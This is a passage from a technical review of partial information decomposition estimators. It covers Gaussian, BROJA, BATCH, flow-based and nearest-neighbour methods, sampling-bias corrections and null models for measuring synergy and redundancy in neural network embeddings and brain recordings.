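|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Blackwell | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Anything made from X1 can depend on the target only through T1, and anything made from X2 only through T1 + T2. A variable that meets both conditions cannot depend on the target at all, so Blackwell redundancy is zero. The four quantities then add up to more than the 0.90 bits the sources provide together. Kolchinsky accepts this and argues that redundancy and union information (everything except synergy) need not add up as the standard equations require. Because the quantities do not add up, the earlier two-source bounds on redundancy do not apply to this measure.

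A target embedding can have far more dimensions than the sources. If two attention heads each output 64 numbers and the target has 1,000, the heads will generally relate to different directions of the target. Blackwell redundancy is then exactly zero, even if the directions almost coincide. Sampling error alone can make identical directions look different, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the heads share no information about the target.

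Kolchinsky tested the method on a simulated controller that pushes a particle towards a target position. The sources are the current sensor reading and a memory of earlier readings, and the target variable is the applied force. When sensor noise was low, all the information in the memory was redundant with the sensor. At intermediate noise, synergy reached 39% of the total, and at high noise all the sensor's information was redundant with the memory. These changes match the controller's known design, which relies more on memory as the sensor gets noisier. As in the earlier Gaussian sum, the synergy arises without any nonlinear interaction, because the force is a weighted sum of the two sources plus noise.

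### Closed forms for many sources

Lyu and colleagues use closed-form estimators to extend their method of conditionally independent copies to more than two sources. To measure synergy of order K, they make such copies of every group of K sources and then of every group of K − 1. The order-K effect is the information about T in the copies of the larger groups minus the information about T in the copies of the smaller ones.

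The main test has five sources and a target made of two independent hidden variables. Two of the sources contain the first hidden variable plus noise that cancels when the two are added. The other three contain the second hidden variable plus noise that cancels only when all three are added. The test therefore contains one interaction between two sources and one among three, but none among four or five.

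| Number of sources in a group | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic effect in bits | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.5 | −1.3 |

The two largest values match the design, and separate calculations identified the correct pair and triple. The effects for groups of four and five remain even with the true covariances, so they come from the definition and not from sampling error. A nonzero effect at order K therefore does not show that K sources interact. Lyu and colleagues interpret a negative effect to mean that larger groups' copies carry less information than smaller groups' copies, and they leave a fuller account of when this happens to future work.

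Calculating the total over all orders took less than a second for 300 sources, but calculating every order separately exceeded a 1,000-second limit with only 15. All the experiments used synthetic Gaussian data, so they don't test whether the assumptions hold for embeddings.

### When activations are not Gaussian

A covariance matrix records only linear relationships. Let X1 and X2 be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, and let T be their product. T is uncorrelated with both sources, so every Gaussian method in this section gives zero for every atom, although the two sources together determine T.

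Clusters cause the opposite error, making the Gaussian formula overestimate information. Suppose the target T is one coordinate of a later embedding, with values around +10 for cats and −10 for dogs, which are equally common, and Gaussian variation of variance 1 within each group. X1 and X2 each encode only whether the animal is a cat or a dog, so they provide the same 1 bit about T, all of it redundant. But T has variance 101 overall and variance 1 once the animal is known, so the Gaussian formula gives ½ log2(101) = 3.33 bits of redundancy, even though each source has only 1 bit of entropy.

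Kolchinsky derived a correction to the Gaussian formula for cases where the errors left after predicting the target from each source are Gaussian, with the same covariance for every value of the source. In these cases, the formula overestimates each source's mutual information with the target by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target's true distribution and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. It overestimates union information by the same amount, so the unique atoms under BROJA are correct and redundancy is too high by that amount. Synergy is also correct if the errors left after predicting the target from both sources together are Gaussian too. Trained classifiers often group their embeddings by class, so high Gaussian redundancy about an embedding may partly reflect this clustering.

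Estimating atoms from high-dimensional embeddings also requires many samples. Sheelo and colleagues note that the covariances can be used directly only if there are more samples than dimensions in the target and the larger source combined. If the target and both sources each have 768 dimensions, that means more than 1,536 samples. Estimating synergy from the covariances of all three variables requires more than 2,304. With fewer, some combination of the sources appears to predict part of the target perfectly, and the estimated joint information is infinite.

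Adding a small constant to the variance of every coordinate makes the estimates finite, but Lyu and colleagues point out that the result then depends on the coordinates' units. Having the minimum number of samples needed to compute the atoms doesn't make them accurate either, because sampling bias remains.

### A convex programme and BATCH

*Quantifying & modeling multimodal interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced two BROJA estimators that do not assume Gaussian data. The first is a convex programme for discrete variables. A researcher bins or clusters each embedding, tabulates how often each of its categories occurs with each target value, and gives the two resulting tables to a standard solver. The solver searches for the joint distribution that matches both tables and has the lowest joint information.

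With 20 clusters per source and ten classes, the unknown distribution has 4,000 probabilities, which a solver can handle easily. The problem is convex, so the solver does not get stuck in a poor local solution. However, its answer describes the clusters, and the solver cannot recover information lost in clustering.

The second estimator, BATCH, works with the embeddings themselves and uses neural networks to represent the unknown distribution. It has four main steps:

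1. Classifiers learn to predict the target from each source alone and from both together.
2. For a small batch of samples, other networks assign a score to every combination of one X1, one X2 and one target value, including combinations of sources that never occurred together.
3. A procedure called Sinkhorn scaling alternately adjusts the rows and columns of the scores until they agree with the single-source classifiers.
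4. Training changes the scoring networks to make the joint information as low as possible.

The atoms follow from this minimum and the information the classifiers extract. BATCH needs a target with a limited number of values because it builds a separate table of scores for each value.

Errors in different parts of BATCH affect different atoms. If the scoring networks do not find the minimum, unique information will be too high and synergy too low. A weak classifier for the combined sources also lowers synergy, because it underestimates the total information. Weak single-source classifiers can raise synergy, because information they miss may appear to be available only from the pair. Each batch also contains only a small part of the data, so matching the tables within batches does not guarantee a match over the whole dataset.

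Both of Liang and colleagues' estimators reproduced the known BROJA values for the AND, OR and exclusive-or gates. The group also ran tests on high-dimensional data generated from hidden factors, some shared between the sources and some specific to one. The design of such data shows only which atom should dominate, so this test is weaker than comparing each atom with an exact value. Later work has used BATCH to estimate atoms for vision-language models, where the embeddings are larger and the correct atoms are unknown.

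### Normalising flows

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a method for continuous data that are not Gaussian. It trains separate normalising flows, which are neural networks whose transformations can be exactly reversed, for X1, X2 and T so that each source becomes approximately jointly Gaussian with the target. It then applies a Gaussian BROJA solver to the transformed variables. Sheelo and colleagues note that their formula could replace this solver.

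Applying an invertible function to each variable separately does not change the mutual information or the BROJA atoms. So if the transformed data are Gaussian, the method gives the correct atoms for the original data. Researchers can also use this invariance to build tests, by starting from Gaussian variables with known atoms and distorting each one with an invertible function. Zhao and colleagues report more accurate estimates than earlier methods on a range of synthetic examples.

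The main difficulty is that suitable transformations may not exist. For example, suppose X is a single Gaussian variable with mean zero and T is X² plus noise. A smooth invertible map of one variable can stretch its values but cannot map x and −x to the same value. If the flows make X and T individually Gaussian, the transformed variables are still uncorrelated, because x and −x lead to the same distribution of T. The Gaussian step therefore gives an estimate of zero, although X does provide information about T. Flows are more flexible in higher dimensions, but they cannot make every relationship Gaussian.

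A class label has only a few values, so no invertible transformation can turn it into a continuous Gaussian variable. Adding noise to the label makes it continuous, but the method then estimates information about the noisy label.

### Nearest neighbours for shared exclusions

The 2024 paper by Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues also introduced an estimator for shared exclusions. It adapts a standard method for mutual information that looks at the distances between samples. For each sample, the standard method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour when X and T are considered together. It then counts how many samples lie within this distance in X alone (n_X) and in T alone (n_T), including the sample itself. For n samples, the estimate is

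I(T;X) ≈ [ψ(k) + ψ(n) − average of (ψ(n_X) + ψ(n_T))] / ln 2

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. When X and T are strongly related, samples that are close in one are usually close in the other, so both counts are small and the estimated information is high.

To estimate redundancy, the estimator counts a sample as close in the sources if it is close in X1 or close in X2, which corresponds to the statement "X1 = x1 or X2 = x2" in the definition of shared exclusions. The other atoms are calculated from the redundancy and the three mutual informations. The estimator can detect nonlinear relationships without clustering the data or assuming it is Gaussian, but the estimates still depend on the sources' relative scale.

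The nearest-neighbour estimator also assumes that the probability density changes little between a sample and its neighbours, which becomes unrealistic in high dimensions. If 10,000 samples are spread evenly through a square, a smaller square that contains one sample on average has sides 1% as long. In a 100-dimensional cube, the smaller cube needs sides 91% as long. The nearest neighbours then differ in almost every coordinate, and the estimator tends to miss fine structure.

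The standard formula can't give more than [ψ(n) − ψ(k)] / ln 2 bits, which is about 12 bits for n = 10,000 samples and k = 3. Even if an exact embedding had infinite information about a continuous target, the estimate would be finite and would depend on the number of samples. The method is therefore better suited to a few neurons or a short summary than to full embeddings.

### What agreement on synthetic data establishes

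Tests with known atoms can reveal programming mistakes, failed optimisation and sampling error. Results from Sheelo and colleagues' solver match those of two earlier solvers almost exactly, which is strong evidence that all three solve the same mathematical problem. But all three used the same covariances, so their agreement doesn't show that this problem describes a real embedding.

Estimators can also agree because their definitions coincide in the examples used to test them. Lyu and colleagues compared MMI, the deficiency-based measure and the 2023 BROJA estimator on five systems in which the target and both sources were single Gaussian variables. All three gave the same atoms in every system, but only because the other two reduce to MMI for a single Gaussian target.

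The choice of synthetic data often favours the method being tested. Gaussian estimators are tested on Gaussian data, and flow-based estimators have an advantage on data made by invertibly transforming Gaussian samples. Real embeddings may instead contain clusters, a few coordinates with extreme values, and many tokens from the same text, which are not independent samples. The error measured on synthetic data is a guide to the error on real embeddings only if the two datasets are similar in the ways that affect the estimator.

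A more demanding test adds a known signal to real embeddings. For each sample, a researcher could draw two independent random bits, add one as an extra coordinate of X1 and the other as an extra coordinate of X2, and include their exclusive-or in the target. This increases the true synergy under MMI or BROJA by exactly 1 bit, even though the original synergy is unknown. Repeating the test with different variances for the added coordinates would show how large the variance must be for the method to detect the signal.

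Comparing estimators that make different assumptions is also useful, but they can agree and still be wrong. A Gaussian formula misses an exclusive-or between low-variance coordinates because the exclusive-or creates no correlation. Clustering the leading principal components also misses it because PCA has removed those coordinates. Both methods would therefore estimate zero synergy when synergy is present.

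## How small samples create atoms from nothing

A plug-in estimate uses observed frequencies or covariances as if they were the true ones. When the sources carry no information about the target, every atom should be zero, but the plug-in estimates of synergy and redundancy are above zero on average. Averaging over thousands of pairs of neurons reduces random error but not this sampling bias.

### Why the estimate is too high

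Suppose a source is independent of a label that is "cat" or "dog" with equal probability. In a finite sample, some values of the source will still occur a little more often with cats and others with dogs. Deviations in either direction raise the estimated mutual information, so they don't cancel. As *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) notes, the plug-in estimate is too high on average.

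The deviations are larger when there are fewer samples for each value. Two sources together have many more possible values than either has alone, so the estimate of their joint information has the largest bias. The estimates for the single sources contain little of this excess, so most of it is counted as synergy.

Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the average error as a series in powers of 1/N, where N is the number of samples. If source and target are unrelated, the leading term in bits is

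bias ≈ (bins − 1)(classes − 1) / (2N ln 2)

For the joint information, "bins" means the number of combinations. The product in the numerator is the number of independent ways a table of frequencies can differ from the table expected if the variables were unrelated.

### Eight bins, two classes and 1,000 samples

Let X1 and X2 each have eight equally likely bins, let T be a fair coin, and let all three be independent. With 1,000 samples, each bin of X1 contains about 125, and a typical split between the two classes is 54% to 46%. The 64 combinations of bins contain only about 16 samples each, and a typical split there is 63% to 37%. The formula gives

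each source: (7 × 1) / (2,000 ln 2) = 0.005 bits

both together: (63 × 1) / (2,000 ln 2) = 0.045 bits

The two-source bounds then put synergy between about 0.035 and 0.040 bits under any measure with non-negative atoms, although the true synergy is zero. The number of bins matters a great deal:

| Bins per source | Joint information | Each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.001 | about 0.001 |
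| 4 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.035 to 0.040 |
| 16 | 0.184 | 0.011 | 0.162 to 0.173 |

The last row is only rough, because the leading term becomes less accurate with about four samples per combination.

With eight bins, the joint estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.008 bits between samples, so almost every pair of unrelated sources will appear synergistic. Testing the mean synergy of 10,000 such pairs against zero would give an extremely significant result.

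A larger dataset helps only if the analysis doesn't become finer at the same rate. Paninski (2003) proved that common estimators, when misapplied, can be arbitrarily wrong even with unlimited data. The formula suggests that this can happen, for example, when a researcher adds bins so that the number of combinations grows in proportion to N, which keeps the bias from shrinking.

### Two 512-dimensional embeddings and 2,000 samples

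For a single-number target, the Gaussian estimate depends on R², the share of the target's variance that a linear regression appears to explain (not to be confused with redundancy, R):

I = −½ log2(1 − R²)

A regression always fits some of the noise in its data. With N samples and p predictors unrelated to the target, the expected R² is p/(N − 1).

With 2,000 samples, regressing an unrelated Gaussian target on either of two 512-dimensional embeddings gives an expected R² of 512/1,999 = 0.256, or 0.21 bits. Using both embeddings gives 1,024/1,999 = 0.512, or 0.52 bits, so the regression appears to explain half the variance of an unrelated target. MMI and BROJA would both give about 0.21 bits of redundancy and 0.30 bits of synergy.

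The redundancy estimate is therefore unreliable here, unlike in the eight-bin case. Another non-negative measure could give no redundancy and as little as 0.09 bits of synergy, but it would then give each embedding 0.21 bits of unique information, which is just as false.

The last column is approximately the MMI synergy:

| Samples | Joint information | Each embedding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
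| 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 1,100 | 1.95 | 0.45 | 1.49 |
| 1,030 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 1,025 | infinite | 0.50 | infinite |

In the last row, the number of samples equals the total dimension of the target and the two embeddings. The regression then has as many coefficients as data points (1,024 slopes and a constant), so it fits the target exactly.

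The bias can also produce false trends. With 2,000 samples, the estimated MMI synergy of two unrelated embeddings is about 0.02 bits when each has 64 dimensions and 0.30 bits when each has 512. Someone comparing a narrow layer with a wide one could conclude that synergy increases with width when neither layer has any.

Sampling bias is rarely the main problem for studies that reduce each component to one number. With two scalar sources, a scalar target and 1,000 independent samples, the bias in the joint mutual information is about 0.001 bits.

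### The bias of each atom

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, measured how the bias is distributed among the atoms. They simulated pairs of neurons whose spike counts combined random activity private to each neuron with activity common to both. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could compare the exact atoms with plug-in estimates from small samples, averaged over 100 repetitions. Most tests used BROJA, and the results also held for I_min and MMI.

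With B bins per source and K classes, the bias in synergy grows as KB²/N, while the bias in redundancy grows at most as KB/N. This is because the joint information requires a table of KB² frequencies, whereas redundancy under these measures depends only on two tables, each relating one source to the target. The study's preprint, *Sampling bias corrections for accurate neural measures of redundant, unique, and synergistic information* (2024), had already found quadratic growth for synergy and linear or slower growth for the other atoms. With three sources, the bias in the MMI synergy among all three grows as KB³/N.

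The discrete bias also grows as the sources carry less information, because the responses then spread over more combinations, so weak effects need the most correction.

### Correcting discrete estimates

One correction that Lorenz and colleagues tested, quadratic extrapolation, uses the way bias shrinks as the sample grows. The researcher computes each quantity from all the data, from halves and from quarters, then fits a curve in 1/N and reads off its value for an infinite sample. Writing I(N) for the estimate from N samples, the fitted value is

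[8 I(N) − 6 I(N/2) + I(N/4)] / 3

In the eight-bin case, the leading term gives 0.045 bits for the full sample, 0.091 for halves and 0.182 for quarters. The formula then gives zero, which is correct. But the quarters have only about four samples per combination, so higher-order terms would leave some error.

Shuffle subtraction instead randomly reassigns the target values to the samples, which destroys any real information, and subtracts the atoms that remain as an estimate of the bias. It tends to subtract too much when the original data carry information, because the shuffled data have a larger bias. Extrapolation usually leaves a small upward error, so the group's preferred "merged" correction is a weighted average of the two.

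All three corrections worked well in the simulations when

N > 4KB²

For eight bins and two classes, this requires more than 512 samples, so 1,000 would be enough for a reliable correction. The correction is still necessary at that size, because the uncorrected synergy is about 0.04 bits too high. If a researcher sorts each of two embeddings into 20 clusters and uses ten classes, the threshold rises to 16,000 samples. Even with that many samples, the no-information formula gives a joint bias of 0.16 bits.

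### Correcting Gaussian estimates

An earlier correction for Gaussian atoms comes from the 2023 paper by Venkatesh and colleagues. It starts from a formula for the bias in the mutual informations. If the target has dT dimensions and the sources have d1 and d2, the joint bias in bits is

[L(dT) + L(d1 + d2) − L(dT + d1 + d2)] / (2 ln 2)

where L(d) is the sum of ln(1 − k/N) for k from 1 to d. (The paper's printed version omits the factor of ½ that comes from Gaussian entropy.) For the two 512-dimensional embeddings, this gives the same 0.52 bits as before, and it too becomes infinite when the total dimension reaches N.

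The formula doesn't divide the bias among the atoms. Venkatesh and colleagues assume that their estimate of union information, which is everything except synergy, is too high by the same percentage as their estimate of joint information. They then adjust the result if it would make an atom negative.

Suppose the true values are 1 bit from each source and 2 bits from the pair, with 0.5 bits in every atom, so the union information is 1.5 bits. In a small sample, the joint estimate might be 3 bits and the union estimate 1.8 bits. The correction removes a third of both, leaving 2 bits of joint information and 1.2 bits of union information. Synergy and redundancy are then 0.8 bits each instead of 0.5, even if the single-source estimates are corrected perfectly.

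Venkatesh and colleagues tested their correction with ten dimensions for each variable and 100 random draws per setting, and found that the corrected atoms came close to the true values. They call the method heuristic, give no theory of the bias in the atoms, and say they cannot tell how accurate the correction will be in new configurations.

Lorenz and colleagues found such a failure with 20 dimensions. The remaining error could reach 30–40% of the true joint information and persisted in large samples. They trace it to the percentage assumption, because union information has much less bias than joint information. I find this convincing because the error follows from the method's arithmetic and also appears in simulations.

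Their alternative generates new samples from a Gaussian distribution with the estimated covariances. The average amount by which the new estimates exceed the value for those covariances serves as the estimate of the bias. They average this correction with shuffle subtraction and recommend

N > 12d

when the target and both sources each have d dimensions, which is four samples per dimension in total. For 768-dimensional embeddings, this means more than 9,216 samples.

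Quadratic extrapolation does not work for the Gaussian atoms, because their bias is not a simple polynomial in 1/N. In the 512-dimensional case, halving a sample of 5,000 raises the joint estimate from 0.17 to 0.38 bits. A straight-line extrapolation from those two values would give −0.05 bits instead of zero.

### Tests on brain recordings

Lorenz and colleagues then applied the corrections to recordings in which the true atoms are unknown. The last column gives the estimated bias in synergy as a percentage of the corrected synergy:

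| Recording | Target | Samples | Bias in synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,209 pairs of neurons, mouse auditory cortex | 2 types of tone | 140 | 60% |
| 36,158 pairs of neurons, mouse hippocampus | 12 positions | 870 | 200% |
| 83 pairs of neurons, macaque auditory cortex | 399 sounds | 43,092 | 800% |
| 15,000 triples of human brain areas (fMRI) | later activity in 20 regions | 256 | 35% |

In both auditory datasets, synergy was larger than redundancy before the correction and smaller after it, which reversed the main finding. The macaque data also show that a large total sample size can be misleading, because the 43,092 samples included only about 108 for each sound. The no-information formula suggests an excess synergy of around 0.01 bits, which is more than the real synergy.

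The different corrections agreed closely, and halving the data barely changed the corrected results. Synergy that remains after shuffle subtraction is good evidence that the synergy is genuine. Lorenz and colleagues say it "proves" this, which seems too strong because they also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the direction of the remaining errors.

Magnetic recordings of brain activity from 30 people provide a better test, because activity before a picture appears cannot carry information about the picture's randomly chosen orientation. The plug-in estimates for this period were well above zero, and the corrections removed the excess. In one analysis, which divided 98 brain areas into three sources, the joint information was about 0.1 bits before correction. The regression formula predicts 0.11 bits for 98 unrelated predictors and 700 trials, and the study had 519 to 864 trials per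 person.

In a discrete analysis of three visual areas, the uncorrected estimates still showed more synergy than redundancy after the picture appeared. The estimated bias was almost 17 times the corrected synergy, and neither synergy nor redundancy differed significantly from zero after correction.

### When high-dimensional estimates can work

Estimation is sometimes possible even with more dimensions than samples. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, showed that neural networks can estimate mutual information from very few samples if a small number of hidden variables account for the dependence.

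They generated two 500-dimensional vectors by passing correlated hidden variables through fixed random networks. The true information between the vectors was always 4 bits. With ten hidden variables in each vector, their procedure gave 4.12 ± 0.23 bits from 256 samples. With 100 hidden variables, the estimate stayed well below 4 bits even with about 100,000 samples. With 500, the estimate was close to zero.

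The procedure trains a network to distinguish true pairs of vectors from mismatched ones and checks its estimate on held-out data during training. Training stops when the held-out estimate peaks, and the researcher reports the estimate from the training data at that point. The researcher repeats this on smaller and smaller subsets and extrapolates to infinite data. If the estimates do not follow a straight line, the procedure requires the researcher to report failure.

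It also worked on noisy 784-dimensional images of digits, paired so that the two images shared only the digit. With 16,384 pairs, the estimate was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, and the true value was 3.32 bits.

These results are encouraging for trained embeddings, which may have such a simple structure, but the results concern mutual information, not atoms. Synergy under MMI is the difference between two mutual information estimates. If each estimate has an error of 0.23 bits and the errors are independent, the difference has an error of about 0.33 bits, which is larger than many of the atoms researchers want to measure. Underestimation doesn't reliably cancel either, because a network may learn the relationship between one source and the target more easily than the relationship between both sources and the target.

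### Checks for a study of embeddings

The first check, before computing anything, is whether the sample size N exceeds 4KB² or 12d. These rules come from simulations of particular distributions, so meeting them does not guarantee reliable estimates, but a study that falls far short needs strong evidence that its estimates can be trusted.

Halving the sample is the most informative check that needs no new method. If the synergy estimate roughly doubles, most of it is probably bias. If the estimate barely changes, sampling bias is unlikely to explain it, although a wrong assumption about the distribution still could. Comparisons between layers, models or training checkpoints should also use the same number of samples and the same number of bins or dimensions. This removes the most obvious false trends but may not remove all of them, because the bias of discrete estimates also depends on how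 much information is present.

Changing the number of bins or principal components is harder to interpret, because it changes the true atoms as well as the bias. Chechik (2006) merges bins step by step, corrects each estimate for bias and keeps the largest. This avoids very fine tables, but choosing the largest of several noisy estimates can introduce an upward bias. For atoms, reporting the estimates for every number of bins or components is better. If an atom keeps rising with every added component, even after correction, it has no well-supported value.

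Evaluating on held-out data exposes overfitting. In the 512-dimensional example, the regression on both embeddings appears to explain half the target's variance in the 2,000 samples it was fitted to. On new samples, its squared error would be about twice the target's variance, which is worse than always predicting the target's average.

A researcher can express held-out performance in bits by averaging log2 [q(t|x) / p(t)] over new samples, where q(t|x) is the probability the trained predictor assigns to the actual target value. If p(t) is the target's true distribution, the expected value of this average cannot exceed the true mutual information. Abdelaleem and colleagues report the training value instead because they argue that the held-out average is usually too low. But an estimate that errs low is safer for deciding whether any information is present. Synergy can still be overestimated,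 because weak single-source predictors can raise it, as they can in BATCH.

All these checks assume that the samples are independent. Ten thousand tokens from 100 texts contain much less independent evidence than 10,000 tokens from separate texts, so the formulas above would understate the bias. Each text should therefore go entirely into one half of a split. If tokens from the same text appear in both training and held-out data, a predictor can score well by recognising the text.

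## What a nonzero atom has to be compared with

An atom can be truly nonzero and accurately estimated without showing anything particular about the network. For example, two noisy readings of one variable have 0.29 bits of synergy under MMI, whatever produced the readings. A claim about a network therefore needs a null model, which can be data or another network that lacks the claimed property but is otherwise similar.

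### Synergy in three Gaussian variables

Random systems are one possible comparison, and many of them contain synergy. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, studied three jointly Gaussian variables with any correlations. Let a and c be the correlations of X1 and X2 with the target, and let b be the correlation between the sources. Then

S − R = ½ log2 [(1 − a²)(1 − b²)(1 − c²) / (1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc)]

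Synergy minus redundancy is always positive when both sources correlate with the target but not with each other. If both correlations with the target are 0.5, for example, the difference is 0.085 bits. It is also positive when X1 correlates with both the target and X2, but X2 doesn't correlate with the target. In that case, X2 provides no information about the target by itself, but it reveals part of the noise in X1.

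Barrett traces the first case to the logarithm in the definition of information. In the earlier example, T is the sum of two independent sources and noise. Knowing either source reduces the variance of T by 1, and knowing both reduces it by 2, so these reductions add up, but synergy still exceeds redundancy by 0.21 bits.

### Larger random systems

*Statistical Dark Matter* extends the question to any number of variables, using O-information, which is negative when synergy outweighs redundancy. For n binary variables, the paper draws the probabilities of all 2^n joint states from a Dirichlet distribution. The uniform version gives every possible set of probabilities equal weight. For Gaussian variables, the paper draws covariance matrices from a Wishart distribution, a standard way to generate random ones. Its formulas give these average values of O-information in bits:

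| Variables | Random binary systems | Random Gaussian systems |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| 8 | −1.04 | −6.83 |
| 20 | −4.35 | −31.1 |

Both averages fall without limit as n grows. In simulations the spread around the average stayed fairly stable, so the share of systems dominated by synergy quickly approached 100%. With eight Gaussian variables, finding one system dominated by redundancy took more than 1,000 draws.

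The result in the binary case arises because the probabilities for any two variables are sums over many joint states, so random differences between the states largely cancel and the two variables look independent. These differences are all visible when every variable is observed at once, so most of the dependence appears only in large groups.

### How far embeddings resemble random systems

If trained embeddings resembled these random systems, finding that synergy dominates a layer would be unremarkable. According to the paper, nobody knows whether large real systems are as synergistic as random ones, and there are several reasons to doubt that embeddings are.

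The Gaussian result depends heavily on how the random systems are drawn. The paper uses a Wishart distribution with n degrees of freedom, which describes covariance matrices estimated from only n samples of n independent variables. Such matrices contain many strong chance correlations. For eight variables, the paper's general formula gives an average O-information of −6.83 bits with eight degrees of freedom, but about −0.007 bits with 80. The result also differs for other families of systems, such as three binary variables with only pairwise couplings, where synergy dominates in 45% of systems.

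Trained networks also have structure that random draws lack. *Statistical Dark Matter* proves that O-information is never negative when the dependencies form a tree, in which each variable depends directly on at most one other. Examples include a set of neurons that each respond to the class label with independent noise, and a chain of layers with each whole layer as one variable. O-information is never positive when one variable depends on several independent ones, as when a neuron combines independent inputs.

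The number of features a layer encodes also affects the sign of its O-information. Suppose n neurons are different mixtures of r independent Gaussian features, plus very little independent noise. The Gaussian formula for O-information then gives a large positive value if r is below n/2 and a large negative one if r is above it. By this calculation, redundancy would dominate a layer of 2,048 neurons if it encoded 100 features, and synergy would dominate if it encoded 1,500.

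*Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (Caprioglio, Mediano and Berthouze, 2025) offers a simpler diagnostic based on the signs of correlations. It takes the product of the three pairwise correlations among any three variables. The product is positive if all three variables follow one hidden feature, even if some of them follow it in reverse. The paper proves that synergy dominates a weakly correlated Gaussian system if all these products are negative, and there were no exceptions in its simulations with stronger correlations. In recordings from 229 brain regions and in data on nine exchange rates, synergy dominated every subsystem whose average product was negative.

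The same paper shows that synergy can arise when variables interact only in pairs, so a negative O-information is not evidence of a mechanism that joins three or more neurons at once.

Comparisons with random systems must also use the same estimator for both systems. *Statistical Dark Matter* generated data with complex dependencies and fitted a Gaussian model to them. The fitted model matched the means and covariances to within 1% on average, but its O-information was consistently higher. Describing the data with fewer hidden factors raised O-information further. A Gaussian estimate for an embedding, or an estimate made after compression, could therefore miss synergy that a more flexible estimator would find in the comparison data.

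### Null models and the claims they support

More specific null models keep some properties of the data or network and remove others:

| Null model | What it keeps | What a clear difference from it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Target shuffled across samples | How the sources relate to each other | The sources provide some information about the target |
| One source shuffled within each class | How each source relates to the target | Dependence between the sources within classes changes their joint information |
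| Untrained network | Architecture and inputs | Training changed the atom |
| Random projection of the inputs | Inputs and number of dimensions | Arbitrary mixtures of the inputs don't usually give this value |
| NuMIT | Joint information and number of dimensions | The atom is unusual for this amount of information |

### Shuffling the target

Randomly reassigning the target values makes the target independent of both sources. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of the Neural Code in the Rodent Temporal Lobe* uses this kind of null for mutual information. It shuffles the recorded activity 100 times to remove its dependence on the stimulus, and calls a value significant if at most one shuffled value is at least as large.

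The same shuffling procedure can produce a null distribution for each atom, but a significant synergy value only rejects the hypothesis that the sources provide no information about the target. It isn't evidence of a special interaction between them. With enough samples, two noisy readings of one variable would easily produce a significant value, because their 0.29 bits of synergy disappear when the target is shuffled.

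Redundancy has the same problem. If the target is the pair of animal and setting in a picture, MMI redundancy is nonzero even when one source encodes only the animal and the other only the setting, because MMI requires only that both sources be informative about the target.

*Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* uses the 95th percentile of 1,000 shuffles as the threshold for deciding whether a neuron responds to a behaviour, and decomposes the information from pairs of neurons in a separate step.

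The shuffle also has to preserve the structure of the data. If every token in a text has the same label, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole texts. Shuffling them between tokens would treat neighbouring tokens as independent and make the null values vary too little, so chance results could look significant.

### Shuffling one source within each class

The researcher can build a more specific null by randomly shuffling the values of X1 among samples with the same label, for every label. This preserves each source's relationship with the target but makes the two sources independent within each class.

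Under I_min, MMI and BROJA, the shuffle can therefore change synergy but leaves redundancy and unique information unchanged, apart from estimation error. Under shared exclusions, redundancy also depends on how the sources occur together, so the shuffle can change all four atoms.

The null works for exclusive-or. Once the label is known, each source determines the other, and the shuffle destroys this relationship, so the joint information and the synergy both fall from 1 bit to zero.

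In other cases, synergy remains. Suppose two units each match a cat-or-dog label 89% of the time, so each provides 0.5 bits. Their errors can be related in different ways:

| Errors of the two units | Joint information | R | U1 and U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Never together | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.28 |

These atoms are the same under MMI and BROJA. The within-class shuffle turns the first and last cases into the middle one, so both end up with 0.21 bits of synergy, although the first had none before.

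BROJA measures synergy relative to the lowest joint information that the two source-target relationships allow. Independence within classes is allowed but usually doesn't give the lowest joint information. A researcher should therefore compare the observed synergy with the shuffled synergy rather than with zero. If the errors never coincide, dependence between the units accounts for only 0.07 of the 0.28 bits of synergy.

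*Information theoretic analysis of proprioceptive encoding during finger flexion* uses shuffled data to represent independent coding by two variables. It compares joint information only with joint information because estimates from tables of the same size have more similar sampling biases, which is an advantage when samples are small.

A continuous target has no classes, so the researcher must first group similar target values or assume a model. In a Gaussian model, the equivalent step is setting the covariance between the sources, conditional on the target, to zero. For two noisy readings with independent noise, this covariance is already zero, so the 0.29 bits of synergy do not change.

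### Untrained networks and random projections

Shuffles test relationships within the data, but a claim about learning requires a comparison between networks. An untrained network with the same architecture and inputs shows which atoms arise without learning. In the language models that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied, synergy was concentrated in the middle layers only after training. Riedl and Rosas note that this pattern appears both in attention heads and in experts, the parts of a layer in mixture-of-experts models that process only some of the tokens.

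The untrained control supports the claim that training produces the pattern, but it does not show which effect of training is responsible. Training changes the size of activations, how similar they are from one token to the next, and how much information the sources provide in total. Any of these could change synergy without the network having learned to integrate information. If each model generates its own text, they also process very different text, so a fair comparison would give both models the same text.

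Shuffling the trained weights within each layer is another useful control because it keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. If the atom stays the same, the learned arrangement is not needed to explain it.

A random projection replaces the network with a fixed random matrix, so each output is an arbitrary weighted sum of the inputs. In the earlier rotation example, the synergy between the two coordinates averages about 0.11 bits over all angles. If two coordinates of a network had 0.1 bits of synergy about the same target, that would be no more than random axes give on average.

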